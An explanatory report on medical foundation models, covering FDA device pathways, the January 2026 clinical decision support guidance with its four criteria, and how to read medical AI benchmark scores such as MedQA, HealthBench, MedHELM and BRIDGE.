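# Medical foundation models: what regulators, hospitals and clinicians require before use in care

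## What medical foundation models are and how far their use lags behind their scores

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. In medicine the data are clinical text, scans or patients' records. Older medical AI models were narrower. For example, a team would collect retinal photographs, ask specialists to label each one for diabetic eye disease, and train a model that could do only that job. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* that developers now train on very large datasets with many later uses in mind, and that the training usually needs no labels. This matters a good deal in medicine, where labelling takes experts' time.

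A model trained without labels learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word of a sentence, a masked patch of an X-ray or the next event in a patient's history. Over billions of predictions, it picks up patterns that carry over to other tasks. Developers then adapt it, often by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of medical examples. They can also leave the model unchanged and supply instructions and reference documents with each question.

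### Text, images and records

A language model takes in and produces text, and often images too. Google made one for medicine, MedGemma, by tuning the general-purpose model Gemma 3 (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). One version has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and accepts text, images or both; another has 27 billion and handles only text. Hospitals and companies can download the models and build their own products on them. The smaller version did well against Med-Gemini, an earlier and much larger model, on benchmarks of questions about medical images. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, which developers can run without affecting any patient.

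The best-known commercial case in imaging is CARE, a foundation model from the company Aidoc. Aidoc (2026) announced in January that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a triage tool that uses CARE, with 11 new indications alongside three existing ones. The tool flags CT scans that may show an urgent problem so that a radiologist can look at them sooner. The approach is attractive because one model can cover many findings, but Muneer and colleagues note that the accuracy of imaging foundation models often falls sharply on scans unlike those used in development.

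Health record models are trained on coded patient data rather than prose or images. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic record software, trains a series called Curiosity on Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from more than 300 million patients. Epic converts each chart into a string of tokens from a vocabulary of 14,704. A token might stand for part of a diagnosis code, a laboratory result sorted into one of 30 ranges, or the passing of six months. The model learns to predict the next token. Given a patient's chart up to today, it generates many possible continuations, and the user counts how many include a given event. If 12 of 100 continuations include a stroke, the estimated risk is 12%. This method doesn't require training a separate model for strokes.

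In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 78 tasks with earlier models named Comet. The Comet models generally matched or beat models that the team had trained separately for each task. But for patients in treatment for high blood fats, the task-specific models did better on every diagnosis the team tested.

The current version has 4.3 billion parameters. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, report its results as AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who went on to have the event above a random patient who did not. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For deaths among adults, the model scored between 0.821 and 0.942, depending on the setting. For sickle cell crises, it reached 0.915 in adults but only 0.820 to 0.847 in children. These scores are respectable,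 but the model is still some way from use in care. Since February 2026, Epic has offered the Curiosity series to researchers at organisations that take part in Cosmos. Nagarathnam and colleagues want further checks of local calibration (whether a predicted 12% comes true about 12% of the time at a given hospital) and of different patient groups, as well as prospective studies of whether the predictions are useful.

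### What "reasoning" means here

Muneer and colleagues describe clinical reasoning as a repeated process in which the clinician combines history, symptoms, examination, laboratory results and images into a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the findings) and revises the list as new information arrives. For a patient with chest pain, for instance, a doctor may consider a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a strained muscle, and will order the test that best tells them apart. Clinicians rarely get all this information in a finished paragraph with four answers to choose from.

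Developers call a language model a "reasoning" model when it writes out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside its answer. In some set-ups the model can also ask for more information or order a simulated test. This looks like a doctor's working, but it is hard to check whether the trace reflects what actually produced the answer.

Exam-style benchmarks test only part of this. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a review of the 2025 literature by ARISE, a research network of Stanford and Harvard. Several studies in the review tested what exam questions leave out. Bedi and colleagues rewrote standard multiple-choice questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The medical content stayed the same, but accuracy dropped sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. Johri and colleagues found that performance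 fell when models had to ask follow-up questions and work with incomplete information. McCoy and colleagues found that models performed closer to medical students than to experienced physicians on tests of reasoning under uncertainty.

Newer models have since replaced many of those systems, as Handler acknowledges, so the results should not be used to judge what is possible in December 2026. In Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science*, a system that questioned simulated patients and ordered tests got 83% of very hard cases right, against 36% for generalist physicians. Gathering information is therefore no longer an obvious weakness, at least in simulation. Evidence from real patients has been scarce. Another review by Bedi and colleagues, of more than 500 medical AI studies, found that only 5% used real patient data.

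### Scores against authorisations

Researchers and companies have built thousands of medical AI models, but according to Harvard Medical School (2026), very few have reached clinical settings. The register of authorised medical devices is the clearest place to measure this shortfall.

Broadly, American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease and no exclusion applies. Authorisation is the FDA's permission to market the device, and it takes three main forms. A 510(k) clearance requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. The De Novo pathway is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

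The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised since 1995. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on it in September, up from 1,451 a year earlier.

| Pathway | Devices on the FDA list, September 2026 |
|--|--|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 |
| De Novo | 40 |
| Premarket approval | 21 |
| Total | 1,614 |

Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the listed devices and cardiovascular medicine, the next largest field, for 154. Some sources give lower totals, probably because they use earlier versions of the list. The list is also incomplete. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page explains that staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, so they can miss a device whose summary lacks those terms.

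According to the FDA, none of the 1,614 use generative AI. A spokesperson for its parent department confirmed this to the trade publication MedTech Dive in the autumn of 2026, and Mesko reports the same. The FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content such as text, images or audio (reproduced in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

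At least one authorised device contains a foundation model, Aidoc's CARE, but the device sorts scans and does not write reports. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a regulatory consultancy's survey, finds that the shift to foundation models is visible in the clearance data but often obscured by regulatory language. For example, FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record classifies the Aidoc device as "Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software". The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

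Even the FDA's count of zero is open to dispute. The law firm Steptoe points to UpDoc, a diabetes app cleared in December 2025, which its maker bills as the first cleared software with a patient-facing language model. A fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and the language model handles the conversation. The FDA may not count the conversational part, but that is only a guess.

Several other generative tools are awaiting authorization with FDA breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers and priority in the queue but no permission to sell. A patient-facing application from RecovryAI received the designation in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports received it in November, according to the company's statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough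 Device Designation* (2026). The rules for judging such products are unfinished. In August the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative devices and took comments until 19 October.

Authorisation is also a weaker sign of benefit than it sounds. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for each device authorised up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The search will have missed trials registered elsewhere or never published, but only a great many of those would change the conclusion that few devices have been tested this way.

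### Three routes into practice

The device list covers only one of the three ways that models enter care. Most everyday use of language models in medicine comes through the other two.

The FDA reviews the stated medical purpose of each device it authorises. Language models outscore physicians on difficult diagnostic cases, but the FDA has not authorised any product that uses a generative model to diagnose such cases.

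The 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service. To qualify, the software must meet specific criteria. For example, it may give recommendations to a health professional, but the professional must be able to review the basis for them independently. Developers can find it hard to tell whether their software qualifies. The FDA has also changed which software qualifies through updated guidance, which Handler reads as a shift of responsibility towards developers and health systems. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, shows how fast a tool can spread among doctors without waiting for an institution to adopt it. Handler calls it a dominant player in decisions at the point of care and adds that doctors often bypass their hospital's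 IT gatekeepers to use AI. The lag between score and use is much shorter for such tools, but they lack an outside check before use begins.

General tools make no medical claims. They include chatbots, software that drafts clinicians' notes and systems that route patients' messages. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that companies are keeping to administrative work until the FDA makes its requirements clear. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's remit, whatever people ask them. In a survey published in *JMIR Mental Health*, nearly a quarter of language model users had used a model for their mental health. Use of general tools has grown faster than the evidence for them, since few studies follow patients long enough to see whether a chatbot led to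 fewer missed diagnoses or better health.

The boundaries between regulatory routes are not always clear. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, and one participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. The route depends more on what makers claim for their products than on the technology. A single language model could draft notes in one product, cite guidelines to a doctor in another and interpret scans in a third, and each product would face different legal requirements.

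### Who has to be satisfied, and in what order

A regulator wants evidence that the product is safe and effective for its stated purpose. In the United States the regulator is the FDA. In the European Union an independent body usually checks the device against the law before sale, and the United Kingdom has its own regulator for medicines and devices. A hospital wants to know whether the tool works on its own patients and records, and who answers for it when it stops working. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools themselves. She thinks vendors should keep their products performing well, but said "that's not always happening".

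Clinicians have to decide, often in a hurry, whether to rely on one answer for one patient. They can trust it too much or too little. In research that Handler cites, doctors followed incorrect AI advice even when they could have detected the error, and made worse decisions than they would have made alone. Patients have an interest in knowing that software is involved and in reaching a human when it fails them. Payers (insurers and public health services) want to know whether the tool improves care enough to justify its price. They have little evidence for judging this, since Lunde reports evidence on patient outcomes for only three devices.

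A chatbot on a patient's own phone may have to satisfy only the patient, but a tool meant for diagnosis or treatment in a hospital will usually have to satisfy most of these judges, in a rough sequence. The manufacturer defines the intended use, which determines whether device law applies. It tests the model on benchmarks and then with clinicians and patients, and it finds a way for users to check the answers. If the product is a device, the manufacturer seeks authorisation in each market and discloses the information about the model that the law there requires. The hospital then runs its own tests and decides whether to adopt the tool. Monitoring begins at launch and lasts as long as the tool is in use, because patients, medical practice and the model can all change.

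## Fixing the intended use and finding out whether the tool is a regulated device

A manufacturer's first task is to write the intended use, which states what the product does, for whom and in what setting. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisory committee on digital health, defines intended use as the general purpose of a product or its function. Intended use depends on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a disclaimer on the label may not help much if the sales team promises something else.

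The test for whether a tool is a regulated device applies to the product, not to the model inside it. The FDA notes that foundation model developers generally don't intend their models to be used as medical devices. But when another company builds such a model into a product with a medical purpose, the product can become a device. That company is then responsible for the product's safety, even if it knows little about how the model was made.

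The wording of the intended use also affects the regulatory pathway and the testing. A maker seeking 510(k) clearance has to compare its product with a device that has the same intended use. A new use, such as diagnosis across broad areas of medicine, leads to the De Novo pathway or premarket approval. If the intended use is only "to support clinicians", nobody can say which patients belong in the test set or what would count as an error.

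### The four criteria

Once the intended use is written down, the developer can work out whether device law applies. The Cures Act exclusion for clinical decision support covers only software that meets all four of its criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets each one. The guidance binds neither the FDA nor companies. It addresses individual software functions, so a single product can contain some functions that the FDA regulates and others that it doesn't.

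Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. The FDA reads this broadly. A photograph taken for some other reason becomes a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A "pattern" means repeated measurements, so a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not. Genetic sequences also count as patterns. Many newer foundation models accept images, and software that uses this ability for a medical purpose usually fails the criterion.

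Under Criterion 2, the software must work with medical information. This covers what clinicians exchange about a patient, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries, and published material such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A radiologist's written report is medical information, but the scan it describes is not. The relevance of the information must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources". For example, a heart risk calculator that used genetic variants with no established link to the diagnosis would not qualify.

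Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software fails this criterion if it advises patients or their carers, or if it replaces or directs the professional's judgement. It can list treatment options, and even rank them, but it cannot give a single specific diagnosis or instruction unless an exception that the FDA introduced in January 2026 applies.

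Criterion 4 is the hardest for a language model to meet. The software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when making decisions about a patient.

### What independent review asks of a language model

The FDA recommends several ways to meet this last criterion, though developers may find others. The software or its labelling should state what the software is for, which professionals will use it, which patients it is meant for, and what inputs it needs and how to obtain them. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and any clinical studies for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their patients. Each output should come with the relevant facts about the patient and a warning if any expected data are missing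 or corrupted. The FDA expects all this even if the software is complex or proprietary.

The guidance illustrates the standard with two products. The first ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographics. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, the reason for the ranking and the studies that best match the patient. This product is not a device. The second ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but the doctor can't open the full reports or see which studies fit the patient best. The FDA would regulate it as a device, although the two products could run on identical code.

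Another example, closer to machine learning, is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling states the purpose, users and patient population, but the product still fails because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent of each other, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

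None of the guidance's examples is explicitly a language model. An official said at a town hall in March that software built on a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations (transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). Developers are left to work out most of the detail.

Suppose a model suggests that a doctor stop one of a patient's blood pressure drugs. Developers can build software that follows the FDA's recommendations by showing the blood pressure readings and kidney results it used and flagging the lack of a recent potassium result. The software would also name the guideline it relied on, with the date or version, and show the patient's details beside the guideline's criteria.

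Describing the data is harder. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that developers typically can't know everything in the large datasets behind generative models. They can describe the medical examples they used for fine-tuning and the patients in their validation studies, but they can't fully tell a doctor whether the original training data resemble the patients in a particular clinic. Showing the model's reasoning trace would not provide that information, and whether such explanations can be checked is a separate problem. A long trace could also overload the doctor with information, which the FDA wants developers to avoid by putting the most useful details first.

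The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A doctor may follow a bad recommendation or fail to act because the software gave no prompt, and both errors are more likely under time pressure. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore does not meet the criterion, however clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations. For example, an alarm that detects possible sepsis from a patient's records is a device even if it does not analyze images or signals.

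Some developers may need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. At the town hall, the official said the FDA has no specific recommendations on how to do this testing. The agency may ask for it if there is doubt about a product.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and re-issued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It replaced a much-criticized 2022 version. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics including the current chair of the Senate health committee argued that the FDA had imposed unnecessary conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute. The new guidance did not change the four criteria, which are set by law.

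The most important change concerns single recommendations. The FDA still considers that software giving one specific diagnosis or treatment fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements of device law, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that gives a single score for a patient's future risk of heart disease.

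Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than exclusion from device law. The product is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the agency can withdraw its discretion for one product or a whole category. To bring excluded software back under device law on safety grounds, the government has to give notice, take comments and issue a final order finding that serious harm is reasonably likely. DLA Piper also thinks the FDA may expect developers to have stronger evidence of validity if their software gives a single recommendation.

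The urgency of a decision used to count under Criterion 3 and now counts only under Criterion 4. The new discretion covers only a failure of Criterion 3, so tools that fail Criterion 4 because of urgency remain regulated. The FDA gives the example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. There is no fixed cut-off, however, and the test is whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis for the advice. The official at the town hall said that some recommendations about harm within 24 hours could still qualify, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

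Under the third change, software that works from a radiologist's findings may now draft a summary for the report that includes a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, provided that a professional reviews and finalises it. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey (*LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*) that the FDA would previously have regulated this function even though it analyses text, not pixels. He said the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases". Software that analyses the image itself is still a device. Software that uses a radiologist's score from a suspected stroke patient's head CT to recommend whether to start a drug is also still a device, because that decision is urgent.

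The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", although the new policy depends on it. Its nearest guidance is an example in which software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but it gives no threshold for this. It is also unclear whether the developer should decide in advance that a group of patients has only one reasonable option, or whether the software can decide case by case. A language model might give five possible diagnoses for one patient and only one for the next. If it has ruled out the correct diagnosis, the doctor will see a single answer presented as confidently as a correct one.

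### Relief for developers or a burden for clinicians

Lawyers who advise companies have mostly welcomed the guidance, but they disagree about how much it changes. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA withdrew an older guidance on the clinical evaluation of software the day after the new guidance came out. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The Congressional Research Service calls the guidance "somewhat deregulatory".

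The case for lighter regulation is strong for simple tools. According to National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026), companies should use ordinary clinical information, offer options and make the reasoning clear to a clinician. A doctor can check a drug interaction warning against the drug's label in about a minute. Premarket review of such a tool would cost a lot and probably add little safety. It also made little sense to push developers to list several options when only one was reasonable.

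Others see this as shifting responsibility to people who may not be able to carry it. DocNotes (2026), a blog, accepts the principle that clinicians should understand why software recommends something, but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. Lotter also mentions the risk that the professional will fail to catch a wrong recommendation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that in October, groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Their campaign is about regulated devices, but the argument seems even stronger for software that the FDA never reviews.

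The second reading is more convincing for language models. The statute considers whether the developer intends professionals to be able to check the tool's advice, and does not require proof that they do. The developer also makes the first decision about whether its own product is a regulated device. It can ask the FDA for a determination, but many products will reach clinicians without one. Since doctors sometimes follow wrong advice that they could have caught, the opportunity to check is a weak safeguard. It probably works well enough when an answer rests on one guideline that the doctor can open. It is much less reassuring when the answer draws on dozens of facts across a long record, since checking it properly could take as long as doing the work from scratch.

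### One model sold as four products

Consider a company that licenses a language model able to take in both text and images, and sells it in four forms.

| Product | Position in the US | Main reason |
|--|--|--|
| Literature search tool for clinicians | Not a device, if users can review the sources | Uses published medical information |
| Differential diagnosis aid for doctors | Not a device, if it lists options, shows their basis and avoids urgent decisions | Informs a professional's judgement |
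| Drafter of X-ray reports | Device | Analyses a medical image |
| Patient adviser | Device, if it gives advice about the patient's own condition | The user is not a health professional |

The search tool is the easiest case because the FDA lists software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers as an example of an unregulated function. If the tool covers prescription drugs, the agency also wants it to keep the information up to date and display the source prominently.

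The diagnosis aid is harder to classify. If it works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and lists several possible conditions, it can fall outside device law. If it gives only one diagnosis because the others are highly improbable, it relies on enforcement discretion. It becomes a device if the company adds electrocardiogram analysis or sells it to emergency departments for detecting heart attacks.

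The X-ray drafter is a device even if a radiologist edits and signs every report, because it analyses the image. The company could avoid this by removing the image input and drafting only from findings that the radiologist has already written or dictated. That product would be less useful, but it would fall under the January policy if it met the remaining criteria.

The patient adviser is regulated because its users are patients. The FDA says it focuses its oversight on generative products that give patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation based on their own details. But software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is likely not a device, and the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for reminders and tracking tools for people with chronic illnesses. For the versions that remain regulated, the FDA has proposed using a grid to judge how much risk they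 carry.

In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The diagnosis aid, the X-ray drafter and the patient adviser would normally fall under this rule. A tool that only retrieves published literature would normally not be a device. The EU has no equivalent to the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so the diagnosis aid could go on sale in the US without any outside review but would need a certificate from an independent body in the EU, where it would also have to meet the other requirements for its class.

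### How a product leaves its stated use

Marketing can expand a tool's intended use beyond what the company has written down. The company might describe its search tool as a reference service in the documentation but tell hospitals that it "catches missed diagnoses", or a salesperson might demonstrate it on an urgent case. Even if each step seems small, the FDA can treat them all as evidence of the intended use. The company may then be selling a device without authorisation, and its test results will have little bearing on the use it now promotes. The simplest precaution is to have regulatory staff check advertisements and demonstrations against the written intended use.

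Open-ended chat is harder to control because the product can move beyond its stated use even if the company makes no new claims. A doctor using the search tool might paste in a patient's notes and ask which drug to give right now. If the model answers with one drug and a dose, it is directing urgent treatment rather than finding literature. One such answer does not necessarily turn the product into a device, because its legal status depends mainly on the maker's intent. But design is also evidence of intent, and a company that sees such answers every day and leaves the product unchanged will find it harder to argue that it only meant to offer a search tool.

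The FDA gave two hypothetical examples in 2024. In the first, an app tells users whether researchers have reported interactions between a herb and a drug. The agency would generally not intervene with a conventional version because the risk is low, but a generative version could also direct the patient to treatment with a different combination. In the second, an administrative tool that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient mistakenly adds a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned.

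These problems are unresolved. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use as a risk of generative AI, according to Eglovitch. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by disabling image uploads, restricting topics, and checking answers for doses or diagnoses before the user sees them. It should also test the product with questions outside the intended use, since users will ask them. The developer needs to retest these controls when the supplier changes the underlying model, because an update could change what the product does even if the developer's own code stays the same.

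## Testing the model on benchmarks and reading the scores correctly

Once a manufacturer has fixed a model's intended use, it usually starts by testing the model on benchmarks, which are cheap and take much less time than a clinical trial. Many claims that AI has caught up with doctors are based on benchmark scores. The scores are easy to misread, partly because benchmarks differ so much in content and scoring.

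### Exams, conversations and task suites

The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, and the score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Nobody has to judge the quality of an answer, so the test is easy to repeat. Leading models now score about 99%, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026).

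In OpenAI's HealthBench, a model writes one free-text reply to each of 5,000 conversations about health. Another language model checks each reply against a rubric, a physician-written list of what a good reply should contain. If someone describes crushing chest pain, for example, a reply might earn points for telling them to call an ambulance. The reply's score is the share of the available points that it earned. The MedHELM paper points out that these rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious replies. That suits a chatbot working alone, but a doctor between patients may prefer a shorter answer.

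A harder version, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' own tasks. In about a third of the examples, physicians were deliberately trying to make models fail (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). The team also had physicians in the matching specialty answer every task, with web access and no time limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 alone scored 48.1, and GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. The software around the model added almost 11 points, so the bare model's score would have been a poor guide to the product. OpenAI made both the test and the top-scoring product, which is a reason for others to repeat the comparison.

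Scores have risen a little since then. Vellum, an AI software company, lists GPT-6 Astra at 63.4, Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5, though newer versions have now come out. These scores are adjusted for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a point on the rubric. LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores, warns that OpenAI's figures are not comparable with those Anthropic reports for its own models. A gap of two or three points between companies' models therefore means little unless the same people tested both models in the same way.

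MedHELM is a suite of benchmarks in one framework. Its developers listed 121 health care tasks, from planning treatment to assigning billing codes, and 29 clinicians reviewed the list. The developers then assembled 37 benchmarks to cover all the main areas. Three language models act as a jury and grade free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The jury is therefore about as good as another clinician at grading these answers, but clinicians don't agree very well on what a good answer looks like.

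The nine models in the published comparison date from 2024 and early 2025. They scored highest on communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89 out of 1) and writing notes (0.74 to 0.85), and lowest on administration (0.53 to 0.63). The low administration scores matter because many companies are selling generative tools for that work.

### BRIDGE and the drop from 92 to 44.8

Exam questions are well written, but hospital notes are full of abbreviations, shorthand and half-sentences. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built the *BRIDGE* benchmark from this kind of text. It has 87 tasks in nine languages and more than 1.4 million samples, including about 138,000 reserved for testing. Of the tasks, 68 use hospital notes and case reports, and the other 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. There are 35 tasks in English, 16 in Chinese and 14 in Spanish. They include picking out every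 symptom in a note, predicting a disease, assigning a diagnosis code and summarising a record. The correct answers come from the original datasets, whose creators reviewed the text by hand or took labels from linked data in the record.

The 2025 preprint covered 52 models. A larger version, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, covered 95 models, 59 clinical sources and 14 specialties, as reported by Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group where much of the team works, in its statement *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*. According to an American Medical Informatics Association talk, the work involved more than 24,000 experiments and 39 million predictions. The best model scored as high as 92 on standardised medical exams but only 44.8 on BRIDGE.

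The best model's 44.8 is an average of scores on different measures, not the share of clinical tasks it handled. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues scored each task from 0 to 100 on its own main measure, then averaged the results. The best scores by type of task ranged from 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, through 69.5 for sorting text into categories, to 9.9 for assigning standard codes. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) treats the average as a share of tasks when it reports that even the best model "handled fewer than half of the benchmark's clinical tasks".

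Scores also depend on how the models are prompted. When models received only instructions, the best score in the preprint was 44.2, so the published 44.8 probably comes from the same set-up. When the researchers added five worked examples to each question, 51 of the 52 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5. Part of the low score therefore reflects unclear task requirements, such as which words in a note count as a symptom, and a hospital could fix some of that with better instructions. Asking models to reason step by step did not generally help; DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell from 44.2 to 42.1.

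The drop is still evidence that exam scores overstate how well models handle clinical text, but it doesn't show by how much, because the two numbers are on different scales. Knowing how doctors score on the same tasks would help.

| Benchmark | High score | System | What the number means |
|--|--|--|--|
| MedQA | About 99% | Leading models | Questions answered correctly |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4 | GPT-6 Astra | Rubric points, adjusted for length |
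| MedHELM | 0.77 | o3-mini, from early 2025 | Average over 37 benchmarks |
| BRIDGE | 44.8 | Best of 95 models | Average over tasks with different measures |

### General models against clinical tools

In the BRIDGE preprint, models made for medicine often did not beat general ones. For example, a medical version of a small Llama model scored 20.2, compared with 29.0 for the general version.

Eric Oermann and colleagues, at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, tested the same expectation on products that doctors already use. Their study, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It compared OpenEvidence and a similar service, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports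 the results of the first two stages:

| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 items |
|--|--|--|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The third stage used 100 real questions that physicians had put to language models. Three reviewers from a group of twelve clinicians judged each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models did better on average and on most individual questions. The two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

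Not all of these differences matter. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA amounts to three questions out of 500. The HealthBench gaps are much larger, but they depend on the grading. An earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used a single OpenAI model as the grader, and OpenEvidence scored 74.3. The journal version used a panel of three models, and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. OpenEvidence and UpToDate have the same MedQA scores in both versions, which suggests that the team reused the tools' answers from autumn 2025 and retested only the general models. If so, the final comparison set newer general models against older versions of the clinical tools. But the general models of 2025 had also won on HealthBench, by 91.7 to 74.8 on average, so the difference in age can't explain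 the whole result.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the row that the study caused. The researchers had added the third stage because peer reviewers objected that general models may have trained on the answers to the public benchmarks. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and claimed that the researchers had a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and been refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the authors disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

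The third stage is the most convincing because it used doctors' own questions and blinded reviewers. Two outside experts told Spichak the same, though one, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, noted that reviewers may favour general models because they write more fluently. The study gives hospitals a good reason to ask a vendor for independent results before paying for a specialised tool, but it doesn't show that patients do better with a general model.

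### How a good score can mislead

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on much of the public internet, so a model may have seen the questions and answers before the test. This is called contamination. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that just mentioning a dataset's name significantly raised models' accuracy. A name adds no medical information, so the models had probably learned the test's patterns or some of its questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of 56 medical benchmarks, found widespread contamination risks that the benchmarks' makers had not addressed. The usual defence is to keep test sets private, as the MedHELM developers do with 14 of their datasets. Wu and colleagues checked BRIDGE for contamination and concluded that most of its tasks did not appear to have been in the models' training data.

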